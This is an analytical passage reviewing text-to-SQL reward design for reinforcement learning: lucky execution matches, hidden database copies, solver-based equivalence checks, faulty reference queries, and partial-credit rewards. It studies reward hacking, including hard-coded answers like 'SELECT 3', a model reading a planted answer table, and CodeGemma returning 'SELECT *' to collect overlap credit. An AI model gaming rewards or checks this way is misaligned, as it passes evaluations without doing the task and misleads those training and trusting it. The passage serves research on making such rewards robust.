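To limit running time, Zhong, Yu and Klein kept a random database only if it separated a neighbour query from its reference when no earlier database had. This left an average of 42 databases per question. Running the reference queries on the whole suite took 75 minutes, compared with 1.2 minutes on the original databases, which is still practical for a developer who needs to label training data only once. But the databases test every part of the reference query, not every part of the candidate. Zhong,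 Yu and Klein warned that the method would need rechecking once researchers began to optimise against it.

### Hidden copies of the database

Rai and colleagues applied a similar test to reinforcement learning. They generated retail databases with eight tables and used 18 question templates to produce 1,302 audit questions. They assembled 2,847 correct queries, 1,814 buggy versions of the reference queries and 2,839 deliberate hacks. The bugs covered 13 realistic mistakes, such as counting orders instead of customers.

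Their stricter reward also runs each query on hidden copies of the database and pays in full only if it matches the reference on all of them. Each copy makes one kind of change to the rows that the question concerns. Some changes preserve the right answer but expose a bug, for instance by giving an existing customer a second order. Others change the right answer, so that a query with a memorised answer fails. Applied to the college database, where each woman now takes one course, the method would work like this:

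| Query | Original | Beth takes a second course | A new woman takes one course | A new woman takes no course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference query | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Join with COUNT(*) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SUM(female_students) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SELECT 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Count of all women | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

All four wrong queries pass on the original database, and no single copy of it exposes all four. The main audit used two copies per question, one random copy that preserved the answer and one that changed it. Rai and colleagues also tried copies chosen to expose the bugs in the audit, which gives an optimistic estimate.

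| Databases used | Buggy queries with full reward | Hacks with full reward | Correct queries rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 29.5% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Original and random copies | 16.8% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Original and chosen copies | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0% |

The random copies cut the rate for buggy queries by 43%, short of the 50% target the researchers had registered in advance. The effect varied by type of bug. The rate fell from 8.6% to 1.1% for queries that counted rows, like the college's `COUNT(*)` query, but stayed at 40.0% for queries that counted all customers, including those without orders, because the random copies did not expose that mistake.

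The 54.1% for hacks depends on the mix of queries that Rai and colleagues chose. It included 1,302 queries that return the known answer as a constant (such as `SELECT 3`), 1,302 that return nothing, and 235 that select the right rows by ID. On the original database, every constant and ID query received full reward and no empty result did, so 1,537 of the 2,839 hacks received it. On the random copies, no constant received full reward, but 54 of the ID queries did because the copies left the relevant IDs unchanged.

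The perfect record on correct queries probably results from how the questions were selected. Rai and colleagues kept a question only if its reference query and the reworded versions of that query agreed on every database. If those are the 2,847 correct queries, as seems likely, none of them could have failed. A second generator, designed without the bug types in mind, gives somewhat better evidence. With its copies, all 3,017 correct queries passed, and 17.2% of buggy ones received full reward.

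A larger database is a simpler remedy for lucky matches. With 50 customers, 29.2% of buggy queries passed, but with 500, only 0.8% did. With a single database of 150 customers, about as large as the original and two copies combined, 7.8% passed, fewer than with the random copies. Every constant and every ID query still received full reward on that database. This matters less for a reward model's training data if, as in GradeSQL, the model that writes the candidates cannot look up the answer. However, even a large database can hold few relevant rows if the question concerns one city in one year.

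Some wrong queries earn full reward because of how the reward compares rows. BIRD's scorer and the reward in the SkyRL-SQL training project compare results as sets, which ignores repeated rows. Under that rule, all 203 buggy queries that dropped a needed DISTINCT earned full reward on the original database. A stricter rule that counts repeats, as the training method DualSQL also does, lowered that share to 28.6%. When a query lists rows instead of counting them, a reward model can't learn from set comparison that DISTINCT is missing, however much data the database holds.

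Public rewards and published systems have the same weakness. AgentTune, a toolkit for training agents, gave a query padded with `WHERE 1 = 1` and an automatic "yes" the same reward as a genuine query on all 314 questions whose answer was yes. Its maintainers have since adopted a fix. Among eight published Spider systems, 8.1% to 14.9% of the answers that passed on the original database failed on at least one database in the test suite. Rai and colleagues call these upper limits because some failures come from tied results or ambiguous reference queries. Nair and colleagues name Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 and SQL-R1 as text-to-SQL models trained with execution match as the only reward.

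### Hard-coded answers and lucky errors in practice

A model that can query a database before answering could find the answer and hard-code it into its final query. In Rai and colleagues' training runs, the model could send up to five queries to the original database, but there was little sign that it cheated. They examined 48 of its wrong attempts by hand and found no hard-coded answers, though 18 of the attempts had passed on the original database by luck. Of those 18, five had an unnecessary filter on order status, four used the order date instead of the payment date, and three counted rows instead of adding up quantities.

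Seven of the 48 attempts matched a product category to the wrong columns or used an invented value, and none of those seven passed by luck. The sample is small, but it suggests that execution labels are more reliable for wrong literals than for wrong counts or dates. This is consistent with Nair and colleagues' estimates, in which execution match was most sensitive to errors in filters. Execution labels may therefore discourage copying 'female' from the question but do little to discourage a familiar join with `COUNT(*)`.

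The exception is a question whose correct answer is zero or an empty list. If no women were enrolled, the queries with 'F' and 'female' would both return 0, and execution match would label both correct.

Rai and colleagues also tried to provoke cheating by adding a table with the answers to half of each database's questions and training the model on some examples that read from it. The model then used the table in 16.9% of its test answers. Reinforcement learning reduced this to 2.1% when the reward used the original database alone and to 1.5% when it used hidden copies. During training with the original database alone, attempts that read the table received an average reward of 0.65, compared with 0.88 for other attempts. Reading the table therefore gave no reward advantage, and the pilot doesn't show what would happen on questions that the model couldn't otherwise solve.

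### Training with the stricter reward

A better audit result did not lead to a better model. Rai and colleagues trained a 3.35-billion-parameter model with GRPO for 60 steps on 445 questions, changing only the reward. One version rewarded a match on the original database. The other rewarded the share of hidden copies of that database on which the query matched, provided it also matched on the original. They ran each version with three random seeds and counted a test answer as correct only if it matched on the original database and four new copies.

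| Seed | Accuracy, original database only | Accuracy, hidden copies | Gain on Spider from hidden copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.7% | 9.0% | +1.9 points |
| 1 | 7.6% | 8.8% | −0.5 points |
| 2 | 14.7% | 7.6% | +3.3 points |
| All three | 11.7% | 8.4% | +1.6 points |

The model scored 9.4% before reinforcement learning. After accounting for differences between seeds, the 95% interval for the effect of hidden copies is −13.7 to +7.3 points on the retail questions and −3.2 to +6.4 points on Spider, where accuracy was 29.3% with hidden copies and 27.8% without. Neither result is distinguishable from chance, and using only seed 1 would have given the opposite of both.

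The researchers attribute the result to how rarely the two rewards disagreed. Between 84% and 88% of the attempts in training passed on the original database, and only 5% to 8% of those passes were lucky. The rewards therefore differed on about 5% to 7% of attempts, so the stricter one gave the model little extra to learn from.

Another experiment used 36 hard questions on which 89% of the initial model's passes were lucky. With the original database alone, the share of lucky attempts rose from 58.8% to 72.9% during training. With hidden copies, it stayed at about 53%. Reinforcement learning can thus make lucky errors more frequent when they are already common enough. Even here, final accuracy was no better with hidden copies (6.3%, compared with 7.1%), although this experiment had only one seed.

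Their DPO experiment is closer to how developers train reward models, because DPO also learns from pairs of answers. The model reached 9.7% with labels from the original database and 8.1% with labels from hidden copies. Cleaner labels therefore did not help in the one experiment on learning from pairs, though the difference is no larger than the variation between seeds in the GRPO runs.

### Searching for a database that separates two queries

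A program can search directly for a database that exposes a mistake, rather than generate copies and hope that one does. *VeriEQL* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that considers every database with up to N rows per table. It treats the stored values as unknowns and writes formulas for each query's result and for the schema's rules, such as which columns must be unique. A solver then looks for values that obey the rules and make the results differ. Any it finds form a counterexample database. If it proves that none exist, the queries are equivalent on all databases up to that size. VeriEQL reached a verdict on 77% of 24,455 pairs of queries, while the best earlier tool of this kind managed less than 2%.

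With one row per table, the solver can't distinguish the college's `COUNT(*)` query from the reference, because the join produces at most one row. With two rows, it can generate a database in which one woman takes two courses, so the reference returns 1 and the `COUNT(*)` query returns 2. The solver must also follow the schema's rules. Without the rule that ids are unique, it could generate two women with the same id and wrongly reject the correct query with `IN`.

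In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu and Choi (2026) used VeriEQL to audit rewards during training. They trained Kimi-K2.6, a large open-weight model, for 300 steps and checked the queries that were rewarded because their results matched the reference query's on the training database. VeriEQL refuted 32.8% of them on average. The rate ranged from 28.8% to 38.4% and didn't fall as the model improved. The 32.8% is a share of rewarded queries, so it isn't comparable with Rai and colleagues' 29.5%, which is a share of buggy queries.

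In one case, the question was how much a customer spends on book orders on average. The rewarded query averaged item prices instead of order totals. It returned the right amount only because each of the customer's orders contained a single item, much as each woman in the altered college database takes a single course.

The true rate of lucky matches could be higher or lower than 32.8%. Zhu and Choi allowed only two rows per table and 30 seconds per check, and they counted a query as sound if VeriEQL reached no verdict, so some mistakes must have escaped. Some of the queries they flagged may also be correct, because they reduced every column to an integer or text and describe no step that runs the counterexamples on a real database to confirm that the results differ.

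*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) included that step. The researchers extended VeriEQL to handle dates and text more precisely, allowed up to five rows per table and ran every counterexample in SQLite, where 93% to 96% were valid. When they applied the test to ten systems' answers to BIRD's development questions, accuracy fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points. Of the queries whose results had matched the reference's, 14% to 19% were not equivalent to it, about half of Zhu and Choi's rate. The two studies used different models, questions and settings, so the gap has several possible causes.

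Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 of these disagreements by hand and found that the generated query was the main problem in only 26%. The question was ambiguous in 10%, and most of the others were due to a faulty reference. One reference was meant to exclude two normal test results but excluded only one because of a misplaced OR, and all ten systems wrote queries that disagreed with it. A refuted match is therefore not always a false positive, because the candidate may be right and the reference wrong, with both returning the same rows by chance.

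Agreement among systems helps distinguish faulty references and ambiguous questions from real system errors. On 36 questions, all ten systems produced a query that returned the same result as the reference on the original database but was not equivalent to it. Klopfenstein and colleagues judged 31 of those references faulty and three of the questions ambiguous, leaving two questions on which the systems were wrong.

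### When the reference query is wrong

Zhu and Choi also audited the reference queries. SQL experts reviewed about 2,500 random questions from BIRD's training set and corrected the reference query in 52.1% of them. They also corrected 26.2% of the questions and 18.2% of the accompanying explanations of terms and stored values, producing a dataset called BIRD-Platinum. When a language model reviewed the same questions, 90.6% of the errors it reported were real, but it found only 24.5% of all the errors, so the corrections required a lot of human work.

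One error, similar to the college example, involved a question about how many of the users who had posted a tweet with over 1,000 likes were male. The reference query counted tweets instead of users and set the threshold at 10 likes instead of 1,000. Execution match against this reference would reject a correct query and reward one that repeated both mistakes. The experts' final check required each corrected query to return a different result from the original, so these errors can change labels.

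The errors also tend to make reference queries simpler than correct answers to the same kinds of question. References in BIRD's training set contain an average of 0.088 subqueries, compared with 0.26 in BIRD-Platinum, and the corrected queries use 29% more aggregations. A reward model trained on the original references could learn to favour simple queries, though nobody has tested this.

The nearest evidence comes from a SQL-writing model that, after reinforcement learning on uncorrected data, used DISTINCT correctly on only 5 of 30 problems that needed it. Zhu and Choi attribute this to training references that also omit DISTINCT. They give no comparable figure for a model trained on BIRD-Platinum, so the size of the effect is unclear.

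Errors in test data can hide flaws that a reward model has learned from its labels. Jin and Zhu corrected 100 of BIRD's development questions and retested 16 systems. CHESS's accuracy rose from 62% to 81%, which moved it from seventh place to first. Tritto and colleagues measured GradeSQL's best-of-N gains on the uncorrected development set. If a reward model had learned to prefer the annotators' typical mistakes, that test would have counted some of those mistakes as correct.

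### Gains from clean data and from reward shaping

In one of two changes to the reward, Zhu and Choi lowered it from 1 to 0.8 for queries that matched the reference's result but were refuted by VeriEQL. They kept the penalty small because VeriEQL can be wrong or unable to handle a query, but this also limits the penalty's effect. In a group with one correct query, one refuted query and two failures, the rewards are 1, 0.8, 0 and 0. GRPO converts these to advantages of +1.21, +0.77, −0.99 and −0.99, so training still reinforces the refuted query. Training discourages a refuted query only when the rest of the group did well. For example, in a group with two correct and two refuted queries, the correct ones get an advantage of +1 and the refuted ones −1.

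The second change is meant to make the model follow the explanations supplied with BIRD's questions. In a pilot, 8 of 33 failures occurred because the model ignored them. For example, one explanation defined "sodium-free" as sodium = 0, but the model wrote sodium < 5. Zhu and Choi therefore required the model to write a "requirement" for each explanation early in its reasoning and a "verification" of each one beside its final query. A missing block incurs a 0.1 penalty.

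A model could satisfy this rule by copying, because a program checks only that the blocks are present, not whether the query uses the explanations. The required format includes the original text of each explanation, so a model could copy that text, add an empty remark and still write sodium < 5. It would lose the main reward only if the wrong threshold changed the result. In practice, the rule seems to have done more than encourage copying. After Zhu and Choi introduced it, only 1 of 23 failures came from ignored explanations, though those numbers are small.

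Zhu and Choi tested how much data and rewards each contribute, using two corrected versions of BIRD Mini-Dev with 498 questions each. Arcwise-Plat-SQL has corrected reference queries, and Arcwise-Plat-Full also has corrected questions and explanations. The table gives the change from Kimi-K2.6's accuracy before training, in percentage points.

| Training data | Reward | Arcwise-Plat-SQL | Arcwise-Plat-Full |
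|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD's training set | Shaped | −7.0 | −5.0 |
| BIRD-Platinum | Execution match | +7.2 | +5.0 |
| BIRD-Platinum | Shaped | +10.0 | +8.8 |

Clean data made a larger difference than the shaped reward. According to Thinking Machines, training on clean data brought accuracy on Arcwise-Plat-SQL to 88.55%, and adding the shaped reward raised it to 91.37%. The shaped reward did not make up for the errors in the original data, even though that set has 3.8 times as many questions. VeriEQL compares a candidate query with the reference, so it can't help when the reference is wrong.

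Zhu and Choi helped correct both the training set and the test questions, so part of the gain could come from learning their conventions, such as how to treat ties. But without reward shaping, a second model, Qwen3-235B, also scored 11.8 and 14.0 points higher with BIRD-Platinum than with BIRD's training set on two versions of Spider 2.0, a harder benchmark from another group.

The gain from shaping is less certain. The 2.8-point gain on Arcwise-Plat-SQL is about 14 questions. Zhu and Choi report one result per setting, and Rai and colleagues saw differences of several points between seeds. The comparison also tests the VeriEQL penalty, the rule about explanations and a longer prompt together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

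### What each check catches and misses

The college queries show where the methods differ. The candidates in the table are for the altered database, in which each woman takes one course.

| Case | Larger database | Hidden copies | VeriEQL | Corrected reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The COUNT(*) query matches by luck | Usually catches it | Catch it if a copy gives a woman a second course | Catches it with two rows per table | Misses it |
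| SELECT 3 | Misses it if the model has seen the answer | Catch it if a copy changes the answer | Catches it if the tool supports the syntax | Misses it |
| The reference uses COUNT(*) by mistake | Misses it | Miss it | Misses it | Catches it |
| A correct query uses IN | Accepts it | Accept it | Accepts it if the schema declares id unique | Accepts it |

Stricter checks can make labels worse when the reference is wrong. If the reference uses `COUNT(*)`, it and the correct query both return 3 on the altered college database, so the correct query gets the right label. If the check adds a copy in which Beth takes two courses, the correct query no longer matches the reference and is labeled wrong. Correcting the references first avoids this, but that step takes the most work, since each BIRD-Platinum question needed at least two experts.

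Hidden copies work with any query the database can run, while VeriEQL does not support some SQL features. Klopfenstein and colleagues' extended version of VeriEQL could handle at least 93% of the matching pairs for each system on BIRD, but only 51% to 61% on Spider 2.0, where many queries use functions that compare a row with its neighbours. But VeriEQL works without a list of likely mistakes, whereas Rai and colleagues wrote most of their edits for the rules of one retail schema.

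*SQLoom* (2026) describes a more general way to make copies. The method samples rows from the existing database, duplicates some of them under new keys, changes values close to the limits in a query's filters, and adds rows to linked tables. It keeps a copy only if the copy obeys the schema's rules and makes the two queries return different results. In the college database, adding a linked row could give Beth a second course, which would reveal the mistake in the `COUNT(*)` query even if no one had anticipated it.

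Neither approach can account for an unwritten rule. If the college allows only one course per student, the `COUNT(*)` query is always right there, but a checker without this rule would mark it wrong because of an impossible copy in which Beth takes two courses. According to *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026), a later version of SpotIt lets users add such rules to the search.

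## Training runs that pay for overlap with the reference query

Execution match sometimes rewards a wrong query by luck, but it never rewards a query for resembling the reference query. Some developers add partial credit for sharing tables, columns or word sequences with the reference, so their training runs show what a policy learns when surface features are rewarded. This is only indirect evidence about reward models that never receive a reference, because copying 'female' from the question into a query raises its word overlap with the question but slightly lowers its word overlap with the reference.

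### The formulas, applied to two queries

For a query y, let S(y) be the set of tables and columns it uses, let B(y) be the set of its two-word sequences, and let y* be the reference. Pourreza, Talaei and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-SQL*, give partial credit for both sets. In each case they divide the number of shared items by the number of items that appear in either query:

schema credit = |S(y) ∩ S(y*)| / |S(y) ∪ S(y*)|,

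sequence credit = |B(y) ∩ B(y*)| / |B(y) ∪ B(y*)|.

Dai, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *ReEx-SQL*, divide by the reference's items alone, so extra tables and columns cost nothing:

entity credit = |S(y) ∩ S(y*)| / |S(y*)|.

In *Sparks of Tabular Reasoning via Text2SQL Reinforcement Learning*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and Fauqueur (2025) score a generated query by finding the longest unbroken run of characters it shares with the reference query, then dividing the number of matching characters by the combined length of both queries. If only the characters in that run count as matching, two identical queries score 0.5.

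Chen, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *DualSQL*, have one agent pick the relevant tables and columns and another write the SQL. Only the picking agent earns credit for schema overlap. If p is the share of its picks that the reference uses, it receives

- 1 for picking exactly the reference's tables and columns,
- 0.9 − max(0.2 − p, 0) for picking all of them plus some others,
- 0.7 − max(0.2 − p, 0) for picking all the right tables but missing a column,
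- half the F1 score of its picks in any other case.

The table shows scores for two of the college queries, the wrong one that joins the tables and ends in `COUNT(*)` and the correct one that uses `IN` and a subquery. The graded reward is calculated on the assumption that the agent picked exactly the items that the query uses.

| Credit | Join with COUNT(*), wrong | Query with IN, correct |
|---|---|---|
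| Schema credit (Pourreza and colleagues) | 1 | 1 |
| Entity credit (Dai and colleagues) | 1 | 1 |
| Graded schema reward (Chen and colleagues) | 1 | 1 |
| Two-word sequences (Pourreza and colleagues) | 12/17 = 0.71 | 5/25 = 0.20 |
| Longest shared run (Stoisser and colleagues) | 69/176 = 0.39 | 19/187 = 0.10 |

Both queries use the same two tables and three columns as the reference, so every schema reward gives them the same score. The wrong query also repeats the reference's join word for word, so it gets three to four times as much credit for matching text as the correct one.

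These credits are only part of the total reward. Pourreza and colleagues give execution match a weight of 3. An LLM judge that compares failed queries with the reference has a weight of 2, and schema credit, sequence credit, valid syntax and correct output format each have a weight of 1. They chose the weights so that no wrong query could earn more than a correct one, and none does in the college database. If the judge adds nothing for queries that pass, the correct query with `IN` earns 3 + 1 + 0.20 + 1 + 1 = 6.20. The `COUNT(*)` query earns 1 + 0.71 + 1 + 1 = 3.71, or 5.71 if the judge gives it full credit.

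The ranking reverses, and the wrong query scores higher than the correct one, when its result matches the reference result by chance. In the altered college database, where each woman takes one course, the `COUNT(*)` query also earns the 3 points for execution, which brings its total to 6.71. If a group contains two copies of each query, GRPO gives the wrong ones an advantage of +1 and the correct ones −1. With execution match alone, all four would tie and the policy would learn nothing from the group. They would still tie if schema credit were added, so the wrong query's lead comes from sequence credit.

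A faulty reference has a similar effect. If the annotator had written `COUNT(*)` by mistake, a copy of that mistake would get a sequence credit of 1 and the correct query with DISTINCT would get 0.71, even on a database where both return the same number. Pourreza and colleagues tried to remove such references from BIRD's training set by dropping the 15% of questions that two language models both flagged as incorrect. Zhu and Choi's experts, however, corrected about half of the references they reviewed.

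### The argument for partial credit

Execution match gives the policy nothing to learn from when every candidate in a group fails. If a group on the original college database contains only the three wrong queries, execution match gives each of them 0. With the weights above and without the judge, the 'female' query scores 3.88, the `COUNT(*)` query 3.71 and the SUM query 2.00, so their advantages are +0.80, +0.60 and −1.41. The update improves the policy by moving it away from the class_report table and towards the right join. But it also reinforces the 'female' query, and does so more strongly than it reinforces the `COUNT(*)` query.

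Pourreza and colleagues tested whether the progress outweighs the harm. They trained the Qwen2.5-Coder-7B model on BIRD, adding one reward at a time. The overlap columns give the average similarity to the reference queries, and accuracy is measured on BIRD's development set.

| Training | Schema overlap | Two-word overlap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.57% | 56.09% | 58.73% |
| Fine-tuning on reference queries | 90.20% | 59.54% | 61.53% |
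| GRPO, execution match | 92.17% | 57.62% | 62.32% |
| Adding valid syntax | 96.41% valid; overlap 92.17% | 58.34% | 62.84% |
| Adding schema credit | 92.95% | 58.34% | 63.10% |
| Adding sequence credit | 92.85% | 62.26% | 63.75% |
| Adding the LLM judge | 92.91% | 61.18% | 64.01% |

The four additions together raised accuracy by 1.69 percentage points, or 26 of 1,534 questions. Schema credit added four of these and sequence credit added ten. Each setting has one figure, so gains this small could be chance, though all four are positive. A run that used only the LLM judge reached 63.75%, the same as execution match with all three rule-based additions.

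Although sequence credit had only a third of the weight of execution match, adding it raised two-word overlap by 3.9 points and accuracy by 0.65 points. The policy learned to write more like BIRD's annotators, but most of that change did not make its queries more accurate. Schema overlap had little room to grow because it was already above 91% before training. More than 40% of the queries were wrong at that point, so most wrong queries must already have used largely the right tables and columns.

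Pourreza and colleagues also tested their models on Spider-Syn, a version of Spider that replaces schema-related words in the questions with synonyms. Although this policy wrote like the annotators, it did not depend more on matching words in the question.

| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Spider | Spider-Syn |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.85% | 66.24% |
| Fine-tuned on reference queries | 68.08% | 51.93% |
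| GRPO with all rewards | 78.72% | 69.34% |

Accuracy on Spider-Syn rose by 3.1 points with partial credit, whereas it should have fallen if partial credit had taught the policy to match words. Fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the whole reference, lowered accuracy on both test sets, and lowered it more on Spider-Syn, where the familiar words are missing. There is no Spider-Syn figure for execution match alone, so the gain may come from reinforcement learning in general, and overlap credit may have added nothing or even reduced it.

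Dai and colleagues found larger effects by removing rewards one at a time. Their starting configuration reached 60.9% accuracy on BIRD's development set. Accuracy fell to 57.8% without entity credit and to 58.0% without the reward for reproducing the reference exactly. Keeping every reward and changing only the weights raised accuracy to as much as 63.4%. A reward's apparent value therefore depends a good deal on how well the developer has tuned the others.

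Removing the execution reward lowered accuracy the most, to 54.4%. That is still above the model's 48.6% before training, which suggests that resemblance to the reference carries useful information. But the run still used some execution results, because another reward, for exploring the database, also gave full marks when the final query returned the right rows.

Stoisser and colleagues went further and computed their rewards without executing any queries. Even their "execution-based" reward is 1/(x + 1), where x is a language model's estimate of how many textual changes would turn the query into the reference. They report that the longest-run reward was the best single reward because it gives a graded signal early in training, but that relying on it alone can lower performance later. This resembles the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured when they optimised against an imperfect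 reward model.

The final scores are less encouraging than that summary. With string matching as the only reward, the Qwen model scored 9.1% on BIRD, down from 9.5% just before reinforcement learning and 11.9% before any training. A compressed LLaMA model improved from 4.7% to 8.2%. Combining all four rewards raised Qwen to 15.5% but left LLaMA at 8.0%. o3-mini produced these scores by comparing each query with the reference instead of running it. Such a judge may also favour queries that resemble the reference, so the scores cannot show whether the models learned to write correct SQL or just SQL that looks similar to the reference.

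### Training on results alone

Yao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1*, argue that partial credit invites reward hacking. Their own reward is based almost entirely on execution match: 1 if the query returns the same rows as the reference, 0.1 if it runs but returns different rows, and 0 otherwise. They found that finer-grained rewards led to "lazy" behaviour, in which the policy optimised for short-term reward over correct queries, but they give no figures or examples.

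They do compare their method with that of Pourreza and colleagues, using the same 14-billion-parameter base model and only BIRD's training data. They report leads of 2.28 points on BIRD, 5.77 on Spider and 2.07 on Spider-DK, which tests domain knowledge. The BIRD lead should be 1.18 points. They list 64.21% for the rival method, but that is the score of an untrained model that Pourreza and colleagues prompted with examples of their trained model's reasoning. The trained model scored 65.31%.

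The two teams also reported different scores for the model before training, because they used different prompts and Pourreza and colleagues had another model prune the schema first. The table uses each paper's own starting score.

| Test set | Partial credit: before → after | Results only: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD development set | 63.1% → 65.3% (+2.2) | 61.5% → 66.5% (+5.0) |
| Spider | 79.4% → 81.4% (+2.0) | 86.6% → 87.2% (+0.6) |
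| Spider-DK | 71.4% → 73.0% (+1.6) | 73.6% → 75.1% (+1.5) |

Most of the lead on Spider existed before either team began training. The simpler reward produced a larger improvement on BIRD, a smaller one on Spider and about the same on Spider-DK. Even the BIRD result doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, since the teams also filtered their training data differently. Prompts alone can matter as much. In another experiment by Yao and colleagues, a better prompt raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 67.9% to 70.5%.

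A policy trained with the simpler reward can do well without any credit for overlap. The 32-billion-parameter Arctic model reached 71.83% on BIRD's test set, the best result for a single model and a single attempt at the time. According to *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, Databricks later reached 73.56% in the same category, also with simple rewards that a program can check. The remaining weakness is the lucky match, and Snowflake's *Arctic-Text2SQL-R2* (2026) describes adding rows to the training databases to expose such matches.

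*Think2SQL* (Papicchio, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) separates two questions that the Arctic comparison combines: whether a policy needs graded rewards, and whether the grades should come from the query's text. Its graded reward compares the tables returned by the generated and reference queries, measuring what share of the returned cells belong in the answer, what share of the answer's cells were returned, and whether the number of rows is right. A query that returns the right result gets full marks however it is written, so the correct query with `IN` is not penalized for differing from the reference.

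They trained Qwen3-4B on BIRD with five rewards. The average covers BIRD and five other test sets, weighted by size.

| Reward | BIRD development set | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.0% | 61.9% |
| Execution match and format | 54.5% | 64.5% |
| Cell comparison and format | 55.8% | 68.5% |
| Cell comparison, 0 if the query fails to run, at least 0.1 if it runs | 59.6% | 68.7% |
| The Arctic reward | 56.3% | 67.7% |
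| The reward from SQL-R1, another text-to-SQL model | 57.0% | 66.9% |

For a model of this size, graded rewards clearly helped, and none of the rewards in the table gives credit for shared names or word sequences. The sparse-reward problem is therefore a reason to give some kind of partial credit, but not to reward textual overlap in particular. The advantage of graded rewards shrank as models grew. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, Papicchio and colleagues got their best BIRD results at each size, 58.8% and 61.3%, with execution match. They suggest that the 0.1 minimum may encourage shortcuts in larger models, though lower accuracy alone does not show that.

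Comparing cells is less useful when the result is a single number, such as a count. Neither the 4 from the `COUNT(*)` query nor the 0 from the 'female' query matches the correct 3, so both queries get the same credit, and a group of such failures gives the policy no signal about which is closer.

### Credit for returning too much

Partial credit for results can also go wrong if it ignores what a query should have left out. In *Reinforcing Code Generation*, Kulkarni and Srikumar (2025) trained two 7-billion-parameter models on questions about athletes and their medals. A query lost 100 points if it failed to run and gained 1 if it ran. It then earned up to 100 points for overlap between its rows and the correct answer, and another 1,000 for an exact match.

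One of the models, CodeGemma, learned to get the partial credit without answering the question. When asked for the city where a badminton player had won the most medals, it joined the medal, format, tournament and athlete tables, filtered on the player's name and returned every column with `SELECT *`. The right city was somewhere in the output, and the query earned 101 points. The model could reuse the query for other questions by changing only the athlete's name, and training kept reinforcing it.

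The 1,000-point bonus did little to discourage this because Kulkarni and Srikumar generated only two candidates per question. When GRPO compares two candidates with different rewards, the better one gets an advantage of +1 and the other −1, whatever the size of the gap. A broad query with 101 points therefore got the same advantage against a failed query with −100 as a perfect query with 1,101 points would have. The bonus mattered only when one of the two candidates was exactly right.

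Over the whole run, CodeGemma learned to write queries that execute, and its share of queries with errors fell from 11.07% to 4.50%, but its accuracy rose only from 49.48% to 49.65%. The other model, SQLCoder, improved from 31.49% to 49.83% under the same reward and did not show this behaviour, so a flawed reward does not lead every policy to exploit it. Two models are too few to tell why they differed.

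Entity credit has the same weakness in principle, because a query that mentions every table and column in the college database gets full credit under Dai and colleagues' formula. They do not report this happening, and their execution reward has a much larger weight, but the formula alone does not prevent it.

The graded reward in Chen and colleagues' system also allows extra items. The college schema has three tables and seven columns, and the reference uses five of these ten items. An agent that picks all ten still gets 0.9, because the penalty applies only when fewer than 20% of the picks are needed. The leniency here is deliberate, because leaving out a needed column can ruin the query, while an extra one is usually just a distraction. The agent that writes the SQL gets no reward for schema overlap, only for returning the right result, plus a small bonus for using its tools.

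Choosing the right tables and columns fixes only some of the system's errors. When Chen and colleagues gave the SQL-writing agent exactly the tables and columns in the reference, the 8-billion-parameter system's accuracy on BIRD's development set rose from 71.1% to 76.5%. Checking the system's errors by hand, they traced only 15.3% of them to the wrong tables or columns. Those errors make up 4.4% of all questions, which is close to the 5.4-point gain. For the other errors, a reward for matching the reference's tables and columns would mostly score the wrong query as high as the right one, as it does for `COUNT(*)`.

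*TRUST-SQL* (Jian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder version of the task in which the policy starts without the schema and must explore the database to find it. In a pilot study without training, the researchers added steps that made an 8-billion-parameter model check its work, including committing to a set of tables and columns before writing SQL. Invented tables and columns fell from 26.4% of failures to 2.8%, but the number of queries with the right schema and the wrong logic rose from 268 to 330.

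One training method rewards the proposed schema for its overlap with the reference query's schema. It calculates a separate advantage for this reward and applies it only to the text that the policy wrote up to its proposal. Only the execution and format rewards apply to the final query's text. By default, the schema reward also depends on execution.

Such a condition involves a trade-off. Suppose the policy explores the college database well, proposes the right five items and then writes `COUNT(*)`. Requiring a correct result for schema credit leaves this good exploration unrewarded, but dropping the requirement lets the policy earn the credit without learning to write the right query. Neither version helps when `COUNT(*)` returns the correct result by luck, because the query then meets the condition. Jian and colleagues report that their full method achieved a 9.9% relative improvement in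 accuracy on BIRD over standard GRPO. The method combines the separate advantage with the execution condition, so this figure does not show which of them helped.

### A learned comparison instead of a rule

All the rewards discussed so far, apart from the LLM judges, are fixed rules. Anyone can work out in advance what they will score highly, as in the college table, and a developer who dislikes the result can change the formula. Weng and colleagues instead use a graph model trained to compare database operations. Whether that avoids surface matching depends on which part of the method is responsible for its results.

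Comparing queries as graphs of operations does not by itself solve the overlap problem. The college reference joins two tables, filters on 'F' and counts distinct students. The wrong query, with `COUNT(*)`, has the same join and filter but counts rows instead. The correct query with `IN` also counts rows, and it replaces the join with a check that the student appears in enrollment. A rule that counted shared operations would therefore still prefer the wrong query. Translation into operations removes differences such as the order of conditions or the choice of table aliases, but the reference and the `IN` query compute the answer in different ways.

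Training on labelled pairs could correct this. A model that has learned from enough examples might treat a missing DISTINCT after a join as serious and the switch from a join to `IN` as harmless. Weng and colleagues' graph model had a much higher AUROC than the rule that compares syntax trees, which suggests that it learned such distinctions. But the model both uses operations and is trained, while the rule does neither, so the comparison does not separate the two effects. It also does not isolate pairs like the college ones, where the wrong query looks closer to the reference than the correct one does.

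Training a policy against an early version of the graph model still exposed weaknesses, so Weng and colleagues added pairs to cover its mistakes. They could not identify these weaknesses from a formula and found them only by looking at queries the model had scored wrongly. CodeGemma's `SELECT *` trick, by contrast, followed directly from a formula that gave credit for including the answer and had no penalty for returning extra data.

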